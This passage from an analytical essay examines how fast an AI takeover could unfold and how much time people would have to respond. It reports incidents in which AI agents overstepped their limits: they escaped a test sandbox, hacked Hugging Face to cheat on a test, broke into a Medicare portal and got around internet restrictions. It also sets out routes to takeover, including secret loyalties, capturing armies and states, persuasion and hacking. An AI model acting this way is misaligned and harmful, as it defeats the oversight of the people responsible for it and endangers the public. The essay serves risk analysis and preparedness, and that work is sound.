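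Tom Davidson's forecast of a takeoff lasting a few years came from an early attempt, published in 2023, to model this process in detail. He measured the takeoff from AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In his model, AI's abilities depended on "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and AI gradually took over research tasks. He had to guess how much AI would help with research, because no company had yet published useful data on it.

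### Evidence from inside the companies

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and thought AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration.

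The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

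Anthropic's safety policy calls acceleration "dramatic" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much with research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

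The blogger thezvi shares Cotra's alarm in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document from September, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that some well-informed researchers had expected even less. A higher estimate six weeks later is what we would expect if the loop were gaining strength, but the system card gave only a minimum, so the two figures don't prove that the rate rose in between. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

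People also still do much of the important work. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and makes few contributions of its own, although METR saw signs that this might soon change. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, still failed in October at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. But since March their success rate had risen from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

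The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, according to a Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's score on its internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, which suggests a much smaller acceleration than the one METR found at Anthropic.

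METR's experiments with public models are also evidence against a strong loop. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had competed for nearly two years. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimated that human experts spend about $2,500 on each percentage point, so they would have gained about 4 percent with the same budget. However, the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements, and Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the ones METR tested.

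Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that METR's horizons describe real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on real tasks that take people up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend would give a horizon 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

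Part of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to a problem, and an employee who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold. Researchers may also give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds down the success rate. Even so, a constant 33-fold gap would delay real research ability by five doublings, or about 20 months at the four-month pace. Naam argues that the gap grew between June and October. If so, ability at real work is also doubling more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

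The evidence supports a substantial speed-up at one company and a smaller one at another, but it doesn't show that either is self-sustaining. The evidence for an explosion would be stronger if Anthropic's rate of improvement rose from twice its old rate to three times over the next year, without a matching rise in staff or computing power. Outsiders may learn of such a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review was published in November, four months later, which is about one doubling on the current trend.

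### Forecasts and the takeover each would favour

Forecasters who look at the same trends differ by more than twenty years. One forecast at the early end comes from Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation. According to thezvi, he projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, possibly with near-full automation by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's mid-2026 estimates are for an earlier step, when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

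*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026, is at the late end of the forecasts. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) in 2047. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. This explains some of the difference from forecasts with earlier dates, because AI could automate most AI research while still being worse than the best lawyers and psychiatrists.

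| Forecast | What would happen | When | Takeover it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, if acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | By late 2027 | Quick |
| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Possibly by the end of 2027 | Quick, or mixed with a very short build-up |
| AI Futures Project | AI programmers matter more to a company than human ones | Mid-2027 to early 2028 | Mixed, with a short build-up |
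| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | About 2029 | Mixed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, on a demanding definition | 2047 to 2050 | Slow, or mixed with a long build-up |

If the early forecasts are right, a quick takeover is more likely, because companies and armies would have little time to come to depend on AI. Given two to five years, AI could first spread through the parts of the economy that adopt it fastest, as in the mixed case. Given more than twenty years, people could hand over most of their work and decisions to AI even if no AI system could defeat them.

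A late arrival date for AGI doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, though. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and still think AI will go from human level to far beyond it within a month. The institute's median dates leave more time to prepare, but they don't show how long people would have once the systems became dangerous. That depends more on whether the research loop sustains itself than on when AGI arrives.

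## How fast capability turns into power

Suppose next year an AI system becomes far better than people at research, planning and persuasion. It still owns nothing, commands nobody and runs on computers that people keep supplied with electricity. To take over, it would need money, force, machines or people who obey it. It could get these by waiting for firms and governments to hand it work, building its own industry, or gaining control of existing institutions.

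### How quickly do people hand over work?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI's power to change the world is what matters most, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide it. Researchers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Each step takes time, so even a sudden leap in AI research would affect the economy gradually, over decades.

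Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors spotting the illness first. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not risk crashes to train them.

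Headline figures can also exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

US Census Bureau surveys provide a rough test of the argument. The share of American firms that said they used AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms will use AI by early 2031 and 90 percent by late 2037. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will double every 28 months and reach half of firms by spring 2029. But these figures count all firms that use AI equally, whether they use a chatbot to edit emails or let AI run a warehouse.

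Spending on AI has grown much faster than the share of firms using it. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Revenue roughly doubled in about the same period that the share of American firms using AI grew by a fifth. Much of the extra money probably came from consumers, foreign customers and firms that already used AI and bought more. Some firms may be handing a great deal of work to AI while most hand over none.

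AI researchers also expect a long delay between capability and full adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, cites a large survey of them. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is probably too large to take literally, because the wording of such questions alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

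The AI Futures Project thinks that much better AI would overcome most of these delays. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. AI could plausibly overcome delays caused by a lack of good ideas, since a brilliant engineer could have redesigned a factory around electric motors much sooner than its owners did. It is less plausible that AI would overcome delays caused by drug trials, court cases or the years it takes a hospital to trust a new machine.

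Adoption across the whole economy will therefore probably take decades, although software and other fast-moving industries may need only a few years. A takeover would have to be slow if AI could gain power only by becoming useful to nearly everyone. But an AI might need to control only a few AI companies, a power grid and part of an army. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they also accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. They wrote this about people who misuse AI, but it applies equally to an AI that attacks on its own initiative.

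### Machines that build machines

To keep running without people, an AI would need to replace the work that many of them do. Its chips wear out, and the factories that make new ones depend on specialised machines, pure chemicals and a steady power supply. Power stations need fuel and spare parts, and someone has to repair the lines after a storm. If the people who do this work disappeared with nothing to replace them, even a very capable AI would soon shut down.

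Robots could eventually do the work, but there are far too few. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that around 17,000 are made a year now. A million humanoid robots would take 60 years to build at the current rate and two years at the limit. If output doubled every three years, it would take about 15 years to reach that limit. Suppliers can raise the limit, but output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

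Growth could be much faster once robots can build factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, describes three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the final stage, very small machines might reproduce much faster than factories could.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, including how much steel, electricity and machinery go into making more machinery. From these, he calculated how fast the whole economy could copy itself if labour were free.

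Suppose a self-contained group of mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories is worth $100 billion. In a year it produces $110 billion of new equipment while $10 billion of the old wears out, so its value doubles to $200 billion. If half its output goes to weapons or to keeping people content, it adds only $45 billion in the first year and takes about 22 months to double.

Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings. That would take about 10 years if all the output goes into growth and nearly 19 if half does. At the three-year doubling time of today's robot production, it would take 30 years.

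In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder says his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials wouldn't be a hard barrier. He also expects people in a fast-growing economy to build cheap, disposable infrastructure. An owner who can double an investment every year has little reason to pay extra for a bridge that lasts a century.

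Growiec and Prettner expect slower growth. They think output could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically increased by 20 to 30 percent a year. Output would then double every 2.6 to 3.8 years. They assume that energy and other hardware don't hold growth back, so growth could be even slower.

Binder's estimate also assumes that robots can already do every job in the economy, which is the hardest part. Today's robots can't, so an AI would first have to design better ones, test them and build the plants to make them. But it might be able to keep itself running on a much smaller industrial base than the whole human economy if it accepted slower chips and had no people to feed. A reasonable guess is that an AI would take about ten years to become physically independent, and perhaps much longer if people tried to stop it.

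### How hard is it to kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could help cause human extinction, which is a harder task than takeover. The Sociable reports that the study considered three means: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. The study concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could do great damage if it had that aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

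Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that his team found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and considered disease more likely to cause it than nuclear war or climate change.

To kill everyone, an attacker would have to reach people almost everywhere on Earth. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors. Changing the climate enough to kill everyone would require industry on an enormous scale and take long enough for people to notice and respond. The RAND study also pointed out that an AI would have to keep running without human maintenance, so it would still need robots and working power stations.

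*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND's study by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would take control first. It could then kill people by simple means, however long that took, because they would probably never regain control. Many genocides have required little technology once the killers controlled the territory.

The reply is right that extinction could come long after takeover, so the difficulty of killing everyone doesn't show that a takeover would be slow. But the reply assumes the AI already has control, and RAND's findings are still relevant to how an AI might gain it. An AI that needs people to survive can't threaten to kill them all unless it is willing to die too. Like Sable, it would have to keep people alive at first.

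### An army that changes hands

An AI that seized a working state would already have soldiers, tax offices and power stations, along with people used to following orders, so it wouldn't have to build them. Pizarro gave orders through a captive Inca emperor for months, and an AI might do the same through a president who trusted its advice.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a few people, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed human supporters, who may refuse or inform on them. AI could remove this need in three ways.

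- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty to himself. Military robots could pass their security tests, enter service and later turn on the government.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use its help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until a coup was possible.

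None of these is an AI takeover, but each could become one if the AI had its own aims. For example, the secret loyalty could be to an AI, as Agent-4 intends in *AI 2027*.

AI wouldn't have to be widely adopted to take power. Suppose an army has 400 units and replaces the soldiers in eight of them with robots each year. Automating the whole army would take 50 years. But if 20 units around the capital could seize the government while the rest hesitated, and those 20 were automated first, robots could carry out a coup after two and a half years, when 95 percent of the army's units were still human.

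Armies may also automate faster than hospitals. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the pressure to let AI make decisions may be strongest in military work, where AI already identifies targets and steers drones. But weapons still take years to order, test and deliver, and most armies still consist overwhelmingly of people.

Once the right military units are automated, an AI could seize power within hours or days, though gaining control of the rest of the state might take weeks or months. It could move this quickly only because people had already spent years giving AI control of weapons and government offices. A system that became dangerous before then would need to persuade people to act for it or break into their computers.

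### Can AI talk people into it?

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting about it with an AI or a person. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

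The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. AI also persuaded 48 percent of the people who initially opposed the proposal, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

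AI's advantage at persuasion came from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders had given them false information.

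In another of the experiments, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of AI's effect on opinion faded, though, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

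Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The charity result doesn't refute this prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing. They had already made this objection to an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus. An officer who joins a coup risks prison or death, and no experiment shows that AI could persuade someone to take that risk.

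Persuasion could still speed up a takeover in smaller ways. The fundraisers had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 10,000 copies of an AI could hold as many in 15 minutes. If the AI needed only a few useful people, it could succeed even if most attempts failed. The fading effect matters much less when the AI needs someone to act today, such as by approving a payment or ignoring an alarm, than when it needs people to stay loyal for years.

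### Breaking into computers

Hacking could give an AI money, secrets and control of machines without anyone's consent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack by letting them attack simulated networks. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on AISI's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of runs, the model completed an attack on simulated targets it had not been asked to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6 percent.

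This is good evidence that hacking ability is improving quickly and that a model may go beyond its instructions. It is much weaker evidence that AI could hold on to a real country's networks, because defenders can disconnect machines, restore backups, call for help and use AI themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people can for years. Defenders had the same tools and often better access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids, which are less well defended.

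What an AI gains from a successful attack on computers depends on what those computers control. If it broke into the headquarters of a mostly human army, it might get plans and passwords, and perhaps be able to send false orders until the officers grew suspicious. The same attack on a fully automated army could give the AI control of the whole army.

### How far human helpers could remove the limit

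| Route | Likely time needed | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adoption | A few years in the fastest industries, decades across the economy | People have to change laws, habits and the way they work |
| An industry of its own | About ten years, perhaps much longer | Robots, factories, chips and power stations take time to build |
| Capture of existing institutions | Hours to months, usually after years of automation | AI must already control the right weapons and offices, or find people who will obey it |

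An AI could take over quickly by capturing a state first and then using the state's money and workers to build its robots. An AI that had to win over the whole economy or build its own industry would take over slowly, unless growth turned out to be far faster than Binder expects.

Human helpers could remove most of the physical limits on an AI taking control. Nearly all of Cortés's final army was native, and an AI might likewise rely on people for almost all physical work. Most of these people wouldn't have to support the AI or even know about it. Power station engineers, for example, would probably keep working if their wages arrived and their orders came from the usual office. The AI would also need a much smaller group of knowing collaborators, such as officials who wanted power or soldiers who thought it was winning.

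An AI that relies on human helpers still depends on people. As long as it needs them, they can stop work, cut cables or switch it off, but they would have to know what was happening and act together. The East India Company's Indian soldiers failed to act together in the rebellion of 1857.

Human workers' power would also shrink as robots improved. Suppose an AI at first needs two million people to run its power stations, chip plants and data centres, and robots halve that number every two years. After ten years it needs only 62,500 people. It could pay a group that small very well, watch its members closely and keep spare workers ready to replace anyone who refused.

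## How much time each pattern leaves for a human response

A response to an AI takeover works only if people detect the danger, decide what to do and carry out their decision before the response window closes. The window opens when the first usable evidence appears, and detection lasts until someone with the power to act understands that evidence.

Suppose a government needs 20 days to understand what is happening, 10 days to decide and 15 days to act, a total of 45 days. In a quick takeover with a one-month window, it would be 15 days too late. Deciding instantly would save only 10 days, so the government would also have to understand the situation or act faster. In a mixed takeover with a two-year window, it would have more than 22 months to spare. In a slow takeover with a thirty-year window, 45 days would hardly matter.

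These windows are round numbers for comparison, and the real ones could be very different. The race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, is a mixed takeover that may leave people only a month or two to respond. The 45-day figure is also invented, but several incidents in 2026 provide real timings for the steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, it found evidence that its agents were probably responsible.

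But OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | What happened | Days before OpenAI made the link |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of part of its research systems, and took that part offline | 15 |
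| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents got onto the internet through a different flaw | 12 |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face began | 9 |

In early July, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent review, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the missed warnings in May and June.

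OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It began cutting off the agents early on 20 July and had shut down work with that family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down a last version it had missed. That was ten days after the alert of 19 July, but 32 days after the alarm of 27 June. If OpenAI had had only one month from the June alarm to respond, it would have finished two days too late.

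Hugging Face responded faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to the police. It still didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the attack was not connected to OpenAI until 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had.

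Defenders can therefore stop an attack on their own systems without knowing who is behind it, but they can't shut down its source. Agents were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's network on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Governments would have the same problem on a larger scale. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker was a key need because it affected how they should deal with other countries. A government that blamed a foreign rival during that week might start a war with a country whose help it would soon need.

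### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

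| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The whole process took 92 days. OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 in the morning to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the flaw on Monday.

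Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The breach was not especially sophisticated, so a more careful intruder might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

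OpenAI now responds faster. It monitors training runs as they happen, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Much of the earlier delay came from habits and procedures, which a company can change in weeks.

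### Pauses and laws

Companies can announce a pause within days or weeks of an incident. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped using the main model from the July attack, and three days later it announced that it had deactivated the model (OpenAI, 2026). A wider pause took longer to become public. On 18 August, 29 days after OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack, Axios reported that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

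The next pause followed its cause more quickly. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, and by 25 September OpenAI had announced that it was pausing most work on its most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, counted this as the company's second training pause since July. Companies may act before they announce it, so these dates don't show exactly when work stopped. A pause by one company also leaves its rivals free to carry on.

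Laws usually take years to pass and enforce. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force 39 months later, in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models 24 months after that, in August 2026. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, which contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double almost 16 times in the 63 months that another such law would take.

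The United States may be no quicker to act. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports on a panel of 24 American experts who assessed 11 kinds of measures in early 2025. They doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The results suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. But the panel met more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and some members may have changed their minds since.

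Legislatures can also act in much less than five years. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction, when hospitals were filling up and everyone could see the need for speed. A takeover that hid its early stages wouldn't create the same agreement that action was urgent.

The table applies the test to these cases.

| Response | Time taken | One-month window | Two-year window | Thirty-year window |
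|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the July models, counting from the alert of 19 July | 10 days | In time | In time | In time |
| The same shutdown, counting from the alarm of 27 June | 32 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| News of the Medicare breach reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement over general-purpose models | 63 months | Too late | Too late | In time |

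None of these cases was an attempt at takeover. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test, and their deception targeted an automated scorer, not people, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. An AI seeking power would have much more reason to hide from its developers, so detection could take far longer. But officials would probably act faster against an obvious threat to their country than they did over a hacked statistics website.

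Known incidents also make detection look better than it is, because nobody can measure the delay for an undiscovered breach. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, and it found the Medicare breach only because the July attack prompted it to search its old records.

### When there is only a month

In a quick takeover, people could use only the plans, equipment and legal powers they already had. They wouldn't have time to draft a law, negotiate a treaty or find out which data centres a company rents.

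AI developers could still save a lot of time by making decisions in advance. If OpenAI had had a rule in June to stop a test whenever agents unexpectedly attacked the company's own network, the alarm on 27 June would have ended that test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff on call wouldn't have had to judge whether the danger justified losing the results. Later tests might still have led to a break-in.

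Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks didn't agree on when to escalate a risk, and governments had no common way to analyse such risks. The researchers recommended that companies agree on procedures and rehearse them regularly.

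There may be little time left to prepare. In a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Anthropic head Dario Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like those in the July attack could take over the entire internet. He was describing a disaster that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, not permanent rule by AI. But if his timing is right, a law that Australia plans to introduce in 2027 could easily come too late.

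### When there are thirty years

A slow takeover gives people time to pass several laws, even if each takes as long as the EU AI Act did. It also gives them time to build defences like those Japan and Ethiopia built against colonisers. But no event like the July attack would alert them that they had to start this work.

People would also disagree about whether anything was wrong. An owner of AI shares, a patient whose hospital has shorter queues and a translator who has lost her job could each judge the same change correctly by its effect on them, yet reach different conclusions. Jedlička thinks people may resist before the worst harm arrives, but their resistance would help only if it lasted long enough to lead to new laws.

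Reversal would meanwhile take longer. Suppose a country could return its tax office, courts and power grid to human staff in two years if it started today, but each year of delay makes the job take 10 percent longer, because experienced workers retire and nobody replaces them. If the country starts in year 18, it needs about 11 years and finishes in year 29. If it starts in year 19, it needs more than 12 years and finishes after the thirty-year window. If it also needs five years to pass the necessary law, the campaign for that law has to begin by year 13, when people may still see little wrong.

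A democracy might make the decision several times in that period and reverse it after an election. Each year in which a new government brought the AI systems back would then add to the time needed to carry out the plan.

### When two years look like thirty

In a mixed takeover, people can easily misjudge how much time they have, because the build-up looks like a slow takeover and gives them no obvious reason for emergency measures.

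Suppose a government thinks it has thirty years before an AI takeover becomes irreversible, but it has only two. It could reasonably hold inquiries, consult industry and write a careful law. If this took as long as the EU AI Act did, the government would finish more than three years too late.

A government that made the opposite mistake, and planned as if it had two years when it had thirty, would waste some money and give up some economic growth, but it could correct that mistake later. This is a reason to plan for the shorter window, provided the plans don't do serious or lasting damage.

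People would also have to notice that a small failure in one system is evidence that others could fail too. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing, but the agents found another within about a day. If a hospital's AI misused its access in the same way, the hospital might fix its own system without telling the power company that used the same model.

### Switching off an AI that has spread

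Many plans depend on being able to turn an AI off, which gets much harder once it has copied itself to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use worldwide, on its own and at short notice.

One option was to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damaged electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering all of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would still shield many computers, and the pulses could wreck the power grid that people needed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own weapons.

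Another option was to shut down the internet. There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many of the companies involved are outside American control. A clever AI might find routes that people had missed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

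The third was to release specialised AI programs that competed with the rogue AI for computing power or hunted down its copies. Nobody knows whether these would work, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had already spread across the world, and that countries should coordinate before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thought these were probably essential. His findings therefore apply mainly to the late stages of a takeover and don't rule out stopping an AI that still runs in a few known buildings.

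Even shutting down AI models can take longer than expected. OpenAI controlled the computers that ran its July models and knew what it was looking for, but still needed nine days to find and shut down the last version. A company could find out how long a shutdown takes by rehearsing one before an emergency.

### Measures that help in more than one pattern

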